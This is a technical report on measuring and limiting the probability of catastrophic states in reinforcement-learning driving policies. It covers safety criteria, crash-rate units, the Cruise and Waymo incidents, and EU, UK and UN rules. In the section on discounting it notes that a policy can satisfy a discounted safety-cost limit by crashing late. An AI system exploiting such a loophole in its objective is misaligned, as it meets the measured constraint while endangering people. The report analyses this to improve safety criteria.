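# Robustness in reinforcement-learning driving policies: the probability of catastrophic states, how it is measured, and what it costs

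## What is a catastrophic state, and how is robustness against it defined?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to pick actions that earn a high score. Engineers use it, mostly in simulation, to train driving policies, which are functions that map what the car senses to what it does next. Training improves the policy's average driving, but a driverless car must also almost never enter a catastrophic state, which is one that nobody can undo, above all a collision that injures someone. The chance that the car enters such a state is its catastrophe probability. Robustness here means a low catastrophe probability across the conditions in which the car will drive.

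### Policies, episodes and reward

In *Robust Learning for Autonomous Agents in Stochastic Environments*, a doctoral thesis written with the carmaker Renault, Lecerf (2022) trained driving policies in simulation to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with no turn arrow. Some of the oncoming cars slowed down for the turning car and others ignored it. Several times a second, the policy receives a state s, which lists the positions and speeds of the car and the surrounding traffic, and returns an action a, such as braking or holding speed. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), because the other drivers' behaviour is uncertain. An episode is one run of this loop, from the approach to the junction until the car has cleared it or hit something.

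The reward is a number the designer assigns to each step. Suppose the car earns 10 points for clearing the junction, loses 0.1 for each second of waiting and loses 100 for a collision. A policy that waits 20 seconds and never collides scores 8 in every episode. A policy that waits 5 seconds and collides in one episode out of a thousand scores 9.5 in the 999 episodes without a collision and −100.5 in the one with it. Its mean score is 9.39. The second policy is therefore better by average reward, the usual training objective.

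*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes the objective as V = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where E is the mean over episodes, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Discounting is often a convenience for the learning algorithm rather than part of what the designer wants, and it causes problems described later in this report. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test problems for learning agents, leaves discounting out of the problems themselves, although its agents use it as an optimisation trick.

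Engineers train many driving policies by imitation instead. They record human drivers and fit the policy to predict what the human did in each situation. This training uses no reward and doesn't show the policy the consequences of its own actions, such as braking a second too late. Human drivers rarely crash, so the recordings contain few collisions and few of the moments just before one. A reinforcement learner can crash thousands of times in simulation and learn from every crash, though what it learns depends on the reward and on how accurate the simulator is. Engineers also combine the two methods, using imitation first and then reinforcement learning.

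A driving policy is only one part of a self-driving car. In the usual design, as Lecerf describes it, a chain of components links the sensors to the motors, and separate software detects objects and locates the car before any decision is made. Crash figures from public roads measure the performance of that whole chain. They are evidence about a reinforcement-learning policy only to the extent that such a policy was driving and the other components neither corrected its errors nor caused it to fail.

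### Catastrophic states

Mathematically, a catastrophic state is absorbing, which means the process never leaves it. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call such states error states and end the episode there. They keep a separate set of final states for episodes that end well, which for a car means reaching its destination. According to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), catastrophic states differ from these final states because they involve damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it.

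Geibel and Wysotzki kept these states out of the ordinary score. In their example, a chemical plant may explode if temperature or pressure crosses a threshold. The score measures the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate for the same number to also account for an explosion that kills people. They also objected that a designer who attaches a large penalty to the error state will generally get a policy that avoids it, but still won't know how probable that state is.

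A collision can become unavoidable before the car touches anything. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph, 40 metres from an obstacle that blocks the whole road, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared, roughly what good tyres manage on dry asphalt. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration, which comes to 51 metres. Even if it brakes immediately, the car will hit the obstacle two seconds later at 28 mph, and no policy can prevent it. At 30 mph, the same car would need only 13 metres to stop. The set of positions from which a collision is unavoidable grows with the square of the speed, as the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* illustrates.

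*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses nearly the same example, with a pedestrian in place of the obstacle, and calls such a state irrecoverable. Every possible sequence of actions from an irrecoverable state leads to a safety violation, though the state itself is not one. Roboticists use the term inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the system follows, given how both it and the obstacles move. Such states are also called dead ends. An engineer can list the safety violations by hand, but the irrecoverable states depend on the physics and are hard to work out. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either overly cautious or fail to give a proper guarantee.

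A state can be close to a collision without being irrecoverable. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) calls any state within a few steps of a catastrophe a "danger state". A car overtaking a cyclist is in a danger state for the whole manoeuvre, and nearly always comes out of it safely. The boundary of the irrecoverable set also depends on which manoeuvres count as possible. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that reactive braking is often insufficient in an emergency, and presents a policy for swerving at the limit of tyre grip. If the obstacle in the example above had left one lane free, a car that could swerve might have avoided a collision that was inevitable for a car that could only brake. The sensible convention is to define the irrecoverable set by what the vehicle can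 physically do, and to count any other collision as a failure of the policy.

Catastrophic states can be defined to include irrecoverable states, from which no decision can prevent a collision. In a deterministic environment, including them doesn't change how many failures are eventually counted, because every irrecoverable state leads to a collision. But each failure is recorded earlier, as soon as the collision becomes unavoidable, so a simulation that ends half a second before the impact still counts as a failure. In real traffic, it is harder to tell which states are irrecoverable, since the driver ahead may swerve out of the way, and some roboticists have replaced the yes-or-no definition with a collision probability for each state.

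A definition of catastrophic states should distinguish collisions by severity. In the example, the car hits the obstacle at 28 mph if it brakes and at 60 mph if it does not, so braking removes 78 percent of the impact energy. Under a definition with a single catastrophic state, those two seconds of braking make no difference, because both collisions count equally. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) studies the last 1.5 seconds before impact, when a policy can still reduce the harm. The simplest way to include severity is to define nested levels, such as any contact, any injury, serious injury and death. Each level contains the next, so the probability cannot rise from one to the next, and a claim about safety means little unless the level is specified. Researchers often use the broadest level. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues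 (2018) counted any collision between their simulated car and a wall as a catastrophic failure, regardless of speed.

A crash rate can count every crash the car is involved in or only those it causes. A car that is hit from behind while standing at a red light is involved in a crash but did not cause it. Involvement is easier to count because nobody has to decide who was at fault. Fault is closer to what the policy controls, and the road example of Uesato and colleagues concerns accidents where the car is at fault. But an at-fault count can leave out crashes that the policy provokes. If a policy brakes hard for shadows, other cars will run into the back of it, and the law mostly blames the driver behind. An at-fault count also leaves out some avoidable crashes, since a careful driver with the right of way can often avoid a crash that would have been someone else's fault. A report of a crash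 rate therefore has to state the level of severity and whether the rate counts involvement or fault.

### The catastrophe probability and its units

Write C for the set of catastrophic states. The catastrophe probability of a policy is

p = P(the episode enters C at some step),

where the starting situation comes from the operating conditions and chance governs everything afterwards. Geibel and Wysotzki define risk this way for a given starting state. Uesato and colleagues average over starting situations too and write p = E[c(X, Z)]. Here X is the starting situation, Z stands for all the other randomness in the car and its surroundings, and c is 1 if the episode ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

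The X in that formula means that p depends on both the policy and the set of conditions it drives in. For a driverless car, the natural choice is the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and hours the system is approved for. How often each condition occurs within the domain can affect p more than anything else. Suppose a policy has p = 10⁻⁷ per trip on dry roads and 10⁻⁴ in snow, and that one trip in a hundred meets snow. Overall p is 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and snow accounts for 91 percent of it. An operator who doesn't run the cars on snowy days reduces p by a factor of eleven without changing the policy.

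Published figures are given per mile, per trip, per hour or per simulated scene. If the rate is a constant λ per mile, the probability of a catastrophic state on a trip of L miles is p = 1 − (1 − λ)ᴸ, or about λL when λL is small. At an average speed of v miles per hour, the hourly rate is λv. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, which sets the break-even rate at 10⁻⁸ per mile. The last row of the table starts from that rate.

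| Per mile | Per 10-mile trip | Per hour at 25 mph | Per hour at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

At 10⁻⁸ per mile, the car has one such accident on average in 10 million ten-mile trips, or in 4 million hours of city driving. Hourly rates make slow cars look safer, because a car driving at 12.5 mph has half the hourly rate of one driving at 25 mph with the same risk per mile, even though the risk on any given trip is the same. Over long distances, λL is no longer a good approximation of the probability of an accident. Over 100 million miles at 10⁻⁸ per mile, λL gives 1, which is the expected number of accidents, but the probability of at least one is 63 percent.

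To convert the probability of a catastrophic state in a simulated scene into a rate per mile, you need to know how often the scene occurs on the road. If a policy has p = 10⁻⁷ per unprotected left turn and the car makes one such turn every five miles, left turns alone contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, double the break-even rate in the example.

### Five criteria

Researchers have formalized the goal of a low p as several different criteria, which are easy to confuse because all of them are called safety or robustness. Five of these criteria cover most of what the driving literature uses.

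| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected safety cost | E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d, with cₜ the safety cost at step t |
| Chance constraint | P(the episode enters C) ≤ δ |
| Conditional value at risk | make the mean loss over the worst fraction a of episodes as small as possible |
| Worst case | the episode stays out of C for every disturbance w in a set W |
| Human benchmark | λ ≤ k × λ(human), for the same kind of crash on comparable roads |

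Under the **expected safety cost** criterion, the designer gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, separate from the reward, and limits the expected sum of these costs. Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular formulations because it has the same mathematical form as the reward, so familiar algorithms carry over. Since the limit applies to a mean, it does not guarantee that every run stays within it, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out about its own definition of safety.

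A limit on mean damage can still allow much higher damage in individual episodes, as a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its mean damage is exactly 5, but it does no damage in about one episode in six and ten units or more in about one in six. Similarly, if damage for a car combines hard braking, close passes and collisions, a driving policy can stay within a limit on the mean despite a few crashes, provided it makes a great many smooth trips.

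A **chance constraint** limits p directly. Wachi and colleagues note that it is quite challenging to solve as it stands, so most earlier work approximates it. The standard approximation replaces the probability of ever being unsafe with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller and can be much larger. If the simulator keeps running after a crash and the car overlaps the other vehicle for 50 steps, one crash counts 50 times and the limit is 50 times stricter than intended.

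Geibel and Wysotzki make the expected cost equal the probability of catastrophe by adding an extra state, to which the process moves after any final state. That move has a cost of 1 if it starts from a catastrophic state, and every other transition has a cost of 0. An episode can incur this cost at most once, so its total cost is 1 if a catastrophe happened and 0 otherwise, and the mean of that total is the probability of catastrophe. With absorbing states and no discounting, the expected-cost limit and the chance constraint are therefore the same condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) reaches the same equality with a similar pair of added states.

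With discounting, the expected cost no longer equals the catastrophe probability p. A crash at step T adds γᵀ instead of 1, so the expected cost is p multiplied by the mean of γᵀ over the episodes that crash. Suppose the policy acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99, a common setting. A crash 30 seconds into the episode comes at step 300 and adds 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. A limit of 10⁻⁷ on the discounted cost would then allow a catastrophe probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is twenty times too high. A crash after a minute adds only 0.0024, so a policy can satisfy the limit by crashing late. Adding a cost of 1 at every step spent in the absorbing state does not fix this. *RECREG* (2026) gives the total from the moment of entry as 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, but that total is still multiplied by γᵀ.

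Discounting weakens the safety guarantee by an amount that can be bounded. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) start from a limit on discounted unsafe steps that would guarantee p ≤ δ if γ were 1. With γ below 1, they prove p ≤ δκ, where κ is the average of γ⁻ᵏ over k from 0 to the last step T. For 300 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 6.4. Dividing the limit by κ restores the guarantee and makes the policy more cautious. They still used discounting because it worked better in their experiments on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They stress that even without discounting, a limit on summed costs is sufficient for a chance constraint in their setting but not equivalent to it, since equivalence requires the cost that can be incurred only once per episode.

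The third criterion, **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), comes from finance. CVaR at level a is the mean loss over the worst fraction a of episodes. (Some authors label the same quantity by 1 − a.) At a = 1 it is the ordinary mean, as *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) notes. As a shrinks towards 0, it approaches the largest possible loss, which makes it seem well suited to rare disasters.

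With realistic numbers it does much less. Let a crash cost M, let m be the mean loss among the worst of the remaining episodes, and let p be smaller than a. The worst fraction a then contains every crash, and uncrashed episodes fill the rest:

CVaR = (p/a) × M + (1 − p/a) × m.

CVaR gives a crash weight p/a, compared with p in the ordinary mean. For p = 10⁻⁷ and a = 0.01, this raises the weight by a factor of 100, to 10⁻⁵. The designer could get the same emphasis with the ordinary mean by multiplying the crash penalty by 100. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR as the expected value after an adversary has reweighted the outcomes, raising the probability density of any one by a factor of at most 1/a.

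Minimising CVaR therefore sets no limit on p. If losses are measured in minutes of delay and a crash counts as 10,000 minutes, crashes add 0.1 minutes to the CVaR of a policy with p = 10⁻⁷ and 1 minute to that of a policy with p = 10⁻⁶. The second policy crashes ten times as often, but it still has the lower CVaR if it saves just over 54 seconds on the slowest one percent of trips. Constraining CVaR does limit p. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) studies this as one of two kinds of constraint. If no loss is negative, holding CVaR at or below K forces p ≤ aK/M. This is a chance constraint whose threshold depends on M, and it is clearer to state the threshold directly as δ.

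CVaR is also hard to estimate. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) observes that only a small part of the data provides information about the far tail. If the probability of a crash is p = 10⁻⁷ per trip, the worst one percent of a million simulated trips is 10,000 trips, with a less than 10 percent chance of including even one crash. The computed CVaR would therefore usually reflect bad traffic jams rather than crashes.

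In the worst-case definition, the designer lists disturbances instead of assigning probabilities: a pedestrian who steps out at up to a certain speed, a road with friction down to a certain value, sensor errors up to a certain size. The policy must stay out of the set of catastrophic states, C, under all of them. Thomas and colleagues adapt this to learning with a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and they value each action by the worst state in that set. The guarantee holds only if the predicted set always contains the actual next state. In their experiments, they went back to averaging over the models' predictions because taking the minimum was probably too conservative and harmed exploration.

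The usefulness of this criterion depends on the choice of W. If W includes a lorry that crosses the median with no warning, every moving car fails and the criterion cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. Geibel and Wysotzki found this problem in a simple grid world, where all policies had the same worst outcome. If W excludes the lorry, the guarantee does not cover that event. A policy that is safe against everything in W has p no larger than the chance that the road produces something outside W, so bounding p still requires estimating that chance.

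The last criterion, the **human benchmark**, compares the car's crash rate with the estimated rate of human drivers and requires a ratio k of 1 or less. Much of its appeal is that it is the only one of the five criteria whose threshold the designer doesn't have to invent, but all the ambiguities from the discussion of severity and blame apply to it. On the same roads, a car can have half the human rate of minor contact but more than the human rate of deaths. The ratio also depends on which humans are counted. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that matches it is worse than a sober adult. Because the criterion is relative, the ratio also changes when human driving does, even if the car stays the same.

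Of these definitions, only the chance constraint directly limits p, the probability of a catastrophic state. A limit on expected cost is equivalent if a catastrophic state has a cost of 1, counted once and not discounted. The human benchmark also limits p if the human rate has been measured at a stated severity. Worst-case analysis limits p only when combined with an estimate of how likely conditions outside the set are. Minimising CVaR lowers the average cost of the worst outcomes but sets no limit on p.

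### Two numbers, and whether a safe policy exists

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed describing a learner by two separate numbers, the probability p of catastrophic failure and the total reward assuming no catastrophic failure. If R is the mean reward over episodes without a catastrophe and R′ is the mean over episodes with one, the average reward is (1 − p)R + pR′, and this average alone is not enough to determine p. A slow, safe car and a fast, deadly one can therefore have the same average reward, but reporting the two numbers separately distinguishes them.

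In his model, an overseer can judge whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic, but only during training, because there is no time to consult it on the road. In the version where training finishes before the policy is used, catastrophes during training carry no penalty. This suits driving, since simulated crashes harm no one. The learner has to match the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, rather than the best policy overall.

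The model assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic record, no matter what the world does. One objection is that this assumption is rather strong. If the world may do anything and the overseer judges by outcomes, then for every crash there is a possible world in which it happens whatever the car does, such as one where a lorry comes over the median. Research on robot motion supports this objection. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* states that ensuring safety forever is not possible in general.

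We can keep the assumption either by restricting what the world can do, which brings back the set W and its difficulties, or by judging decisions instead of outcomes. Christiano's description is closer to the second, since he would mark a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations it could fairly have been expected to handle. For cars, this means counting only the crashes where the car is at fault, rather than every crash it is involved in, so someone has to decide what a reasonable driver would have done.

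Other definitions do not assume that a perfectly safe policy exists. *ROSARL* (2023) defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe final state, even if that minimum is above zero. In driving, however, the policy with the lowest p may well be one that never leaves the kerb. Lecerf discusses this as the freezing robot problem, in which a machine spends so long reducing the risk of its actions that it takes none, and concludes that some risk has to be acceptable. Geibel and Wysotzki had earlier granted that avoiding error states completely is in general impossible, and sought the highest reward among policies whose risk stays below a threshold the user chooses. This formulation keeps Christiano's two numbers and requires only that some policy has a p below the threshold. If the threshold is strict enough and the road hard enough, there may be no policy that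 both meets it and gets the car anywhere.

### Another meaning of robustness

In much of machine learning, "robustness" means resistance to altered inputs, such as a camera image with added noise or a stop sign with a sticker on it. The usual condition is that the policy should give the same action for every input within a small distance of the original. This condition ignores the action's consequences, so a policy can meet it and still drive into an unlit pedestrian because it misreads the original image and every nearby image in the same way. A policy can also fail the condition badly on a pattern that nobody ever paints on a road and still have a very low p.

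Safety researchers use the term "robustness" loosely. Leike and colleagues apply it to any problem in which the reward already expresses what the designer wants but the agent still performs poorly, and they list changed conditions and hostile agents as separate cases. Altered inputs contribute to the catastrophe probability according to how often they occur multiplied by how often they then lead to a crash. Engineers can measure how often dirt gets on a lens, but the frequency of deliberate attacks depends on the attacker, who may choose the moment when the car is most vulnerable. An estimate of p from ordinary driving therefore leaves out such attacks.

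## Why does deployment depend on a very low catastrophe probability?

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 8,000 years to cover 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless taxis that drives 4 million miles a week covers that distance in 25 weeks. A large fleet will therefore regularly have accidents that most drivers never experience, unless its accident rate per mile is extremely low. The table gives the expected number of these accidents for a fleet of that size.

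| Accidents per mile | Per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (one per million miles) | 4 | 208 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 | 21 |
| 10⁻⁸ (one per 100 million miles) | 0.04 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.004 | 0.2 |

Four million miles a week is a realistic figure. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British Department for Transport consultation paper on safety rules, cites an earlier Waymo count of 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo therefore averaged nearly 3 million miles a week between those dates, and its current weekly mileage is presumably higher because it has kept adding cities.

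Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If the fleet in the table matched that rate, it would have about two a year, with a 40 percent chance of at least one in any three months. Fatal accidents would also increase as the industry grows. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP story, cites the International Energy Agency's count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 and its forecast of 700,000 to 3 million worldwide by 2035. If each drives 50,000 miles a year at the human rate of 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per mile, the 2025 fleet would have 4 a year and the 2035 fleet would have 350 to 1,500. Human drivers might have just as many over the same distance, but a handful of companies would be held responsible for all of the robotaxis' accidents.

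### The cost of a single crash

The break-even rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile in the example from Uesato and colleagues was an assumption, but rough commercial figures give a similar one. Suppose a fleet earns 20 cents a mile after running costs, and a severe crash costs the operator $20 million in compensation, legal fees and lost business. The operator needs 100 million miles to earn back the cost of one crash. In general, the break-even rate is m/K, where m is the margin per mile and K is the cost of a crash. At 10⁻⁶ per mile, the fleet in the table would earn $800,000 a week and lose an average of $80 million to crashes. At 10⁻⁹, it would lose an average of $80,000 a week and keep 90% of its earnings.

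K also tends to grow with the fleet because the cars share their software. A fault in a driving policy is present in every car that runs it, so the operator or the regulator may have to stop them all. When a human driver causes a fatal crash, the authorities can take away that driver's licence, but the crash tells them little about how anyone else drives. Ten weeks without service would cost this fleet another $8 million in earnings, before rent and wages. A fleet ten times the size would lose $80 million and would need a lower crash rate per mile to stay profitable.

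Public reaction raises K further. A person hit by a driverless car can be identified and often appears on video, but nobody can identify the pedestrians whom a human driver would have hit and a driverless car did not. The JRC, the European Commission's in-house science service, says manufacturers may consider the particularly low acceptance of automated-vehicle crashes when they decide what level of safety is sufficient.

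The best-known example is Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors (GM). In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. In December 2024, GM announced that it would no longer fund the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

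The crash alone does not account for the whole $10 billion. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, in a dispute over whether the company had shown officials the video of the dragging. GM said it left because of the cost of expansion and growing competition. Still, Cruise never regained the position it had on 1 October. In the recall notice it filed that November, the company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That risk is tiny per trip, but at that rate a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would average one such crash every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

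The case also shows why it matters whether crashes are counted by involvement or by fault. A human driver caused the first impact, so a count of at-fault crashes might have left the incident out. But the car itself caused the dragging, through a decision made after the collision, when most simulated episodes would already have ended.

### Flooded roads and school buses

Waymo has had to recall vehicles and suspend service over incidents much less serious than a catastrophe. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph. According to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026), the company announced a recall of up to 3,791 vehicles in May. In the United States, "recall" is the legal term for correcting a safety defect, even if the cars don't return to a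 workshop. For this recall, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, updated its maps and installed interim software.

Waymo believed that it could fix the software without interrupting service. Then videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and by 22 May it had suspended service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, including Dallas, Houston and Austin. The suspensions were temporary, and in August the company opened its service in Dallas and Houston to anyone with the app.

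Tighter weather limits, like keeping cars off snowy roads, reduce the catastrophe probability without changing the policy, but they leave passengers without a taxi when it rains hard. Floods also cause incidents in clusters, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose a car meets a flooded road once in a million miles and drives into the water one time in ten. The rate is 10⁻⁷ per mile, which averages to one incident every two or three weeks for a fleet the size of the one in the table. But a storm puts many cars in front of floodwater within the same hour, so many of those incidents would happen close together.

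The school-bus cases involve no collision. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta, and in December 2025 the company issued a software recall. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. According to The Machine Record (2026), a register of robot incidents that relies here on press reports, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA noted that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place.

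That finding shows that the probability of passing a bus is still well above zero, for a mistake that might one day kill a child. It does not show that the fix did nothing. Because the fleet has been growing, it probably drove more miles and met more buses in the year after the fix than in the year before. Attention from regulators and schools may also have increased reporting. To judge the fix, we would need the probability of passing a bus per encounter, before and after it.

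One of the incidents, in Austin on 12 January 2026, also shows how hard it is to attribute a failure to the driving policy. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had correctly stopped the car before a human overruled it, although one could argue that a car able to detect two extended stop arms shouldn't have needed human confirmation.

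In both cases, Waymo had to act before anyone had reported a serious injury. Passing a stopped school bus is a danger state that nearly always ends harmlessly. Regulators who waited for injuries would have too few events to learn from, and would have failed to prevent those injuries. An operator therefore needs a low probability of visible near misses as well as of catastrophes, which is harder to achieve because near misses are much more common.

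### What the rules require

Of the main laws and standards, only the European Union's includes a figure for the acceptable probability of death, and that figure is a suggestion in a footnote.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, publishes in full, combines two of the criteria defined earlier. The first is a worst-case test. The regulation lists situations in which the car must avoid a collision, whatever their frequency. When another vehicle cuts in, for instance, the duty to avoid it depends on the time to collision, meaning the seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The values in the regulation follow from

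T = v/(2b) + 0.1 + 0.15,

where v is the closing speed and b is a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared. The v/(2b) term is the time margin used up by braking, 0.1 seconds is the delay before the brakes respond, and 0.15 is half the time they take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, T is 1.64 seconds. If the other vehicle cuts in later than that, the regulation no longer requires the car to avoid it.

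The EU rule's requirements for pedestrians depend on whether the car could have seen them. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting anyone in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The second NTSB investigation that Land Line describes concerned a hidden pedestrian. A student in Santa Monica got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. The EU rule would require a car travelling at that speed to slow to under 5 mph before impact.

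The regulation also requires a limit on the risk that remains after these tests. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing a system to market, based on accident data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches in the EU. The manufacturer may use another metric if it can show the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport.

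The footnote gives no speed, so the rate per mile depends on how fast the car travels. At an average of 30 mph, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate. At 10 mph, it is one per 100 million miles, which matches the American rate. At 30 mph, the fleet in the table would spend nearly 7 million hours on the road and have about 0.7 deaths a year at the suggested limit.

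The footnote's figure is also less strict than the regulation's text. Under the regulation, manufacturers should consider how safely careful drivers perform, but the JRC notes that the figure comes from aggregate accident data and does not account for this. A figure for careful drivers alone would be lower. The JRC adds that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

So far, a cap on registrations has limited how much depends on this number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) restates the existing rule that manufacturers may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a driverless type per year, and begins to lift that cap for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. If 1,500 taxis each drove 50,000 miles a year at 30 mph, the suggested rate would mean one death every four years.

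Britain judges the safety of automated vehicles against human drivers and has not set a numerical limit. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles. The official legislation site still lists the section as not in force. The Department for Transport's draft principles, published in June 2026, set the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

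The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, though some of those consulted wanted one. Driverless services in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, human crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. A vehicle will also not have driven enough to produce crash statistics by the time the minister has to decide whether to authorise it.

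Instead, the draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. The department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This inference is reasonable for people, because an examiner who watches a learner handle a busy roundabout can guess fairly well how the same person would treat a flooded road. It is weaker for a driving policy, which may be excellent at roundabouts and still enter floodwater at 40 mph. On a test drive of 300 miles, a policy that crashes seriously once per million miles and one that does so once per 100 million miles would each have a better than 99.9 percent chance of finishing without a serious crash. The Act's yearly monitoring could eventually distinguish them, but only after both were carrying passengers. The department also expects evidence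 from simulation and test tracks, and the value of the authorisation will depend mostly on how good that evidence is.

The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Its vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). An official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to the CTV News story. A vehicle approved in one country that belongs to the older of two underlying agreements can be sold in the other member countries without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted to add the same rules to the other agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

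According to UN News (2026), the regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They do this largely through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. In session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative explained that the draft relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. This lets assessors consider hazards that nobody thought to put in a test, but it also means that two manufacturers could satisfy the same wording with quite different catastrophe probabilities.

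Two industry standards guide the writing of such arguments. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot see through fog or a policy that misjudges an unusual scene. Much of it deals with dangerous situations the designers do not yet know about. Manufacturers set their own targets for the remaining risk, and the JRC refers them to the standard's annexes for methods of sampling scenarios. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover. Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate.

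Waymo formally reviews the safety of its system before deployment and has published its acceptance criteria. These include a prediction of collision risk, so the decision depends partly on an estimated probability. But the company that wants to launch also chooses the threshold and produces the estimate. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer does much the same, though an approval authority examines the result.

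These rules apply to the whole vehicle, and none mentions reinforcement learning. A vehicle with a mediocre policy might therefore pass if other components catch the policy's mistakes.

### Does the market supply robustness?

If nobody can sell an unreliable driverless car, companies have to make their cars reliable whether or not regulators require it. On this view, commercial pressure will make catastrophes rare enough for deployment.

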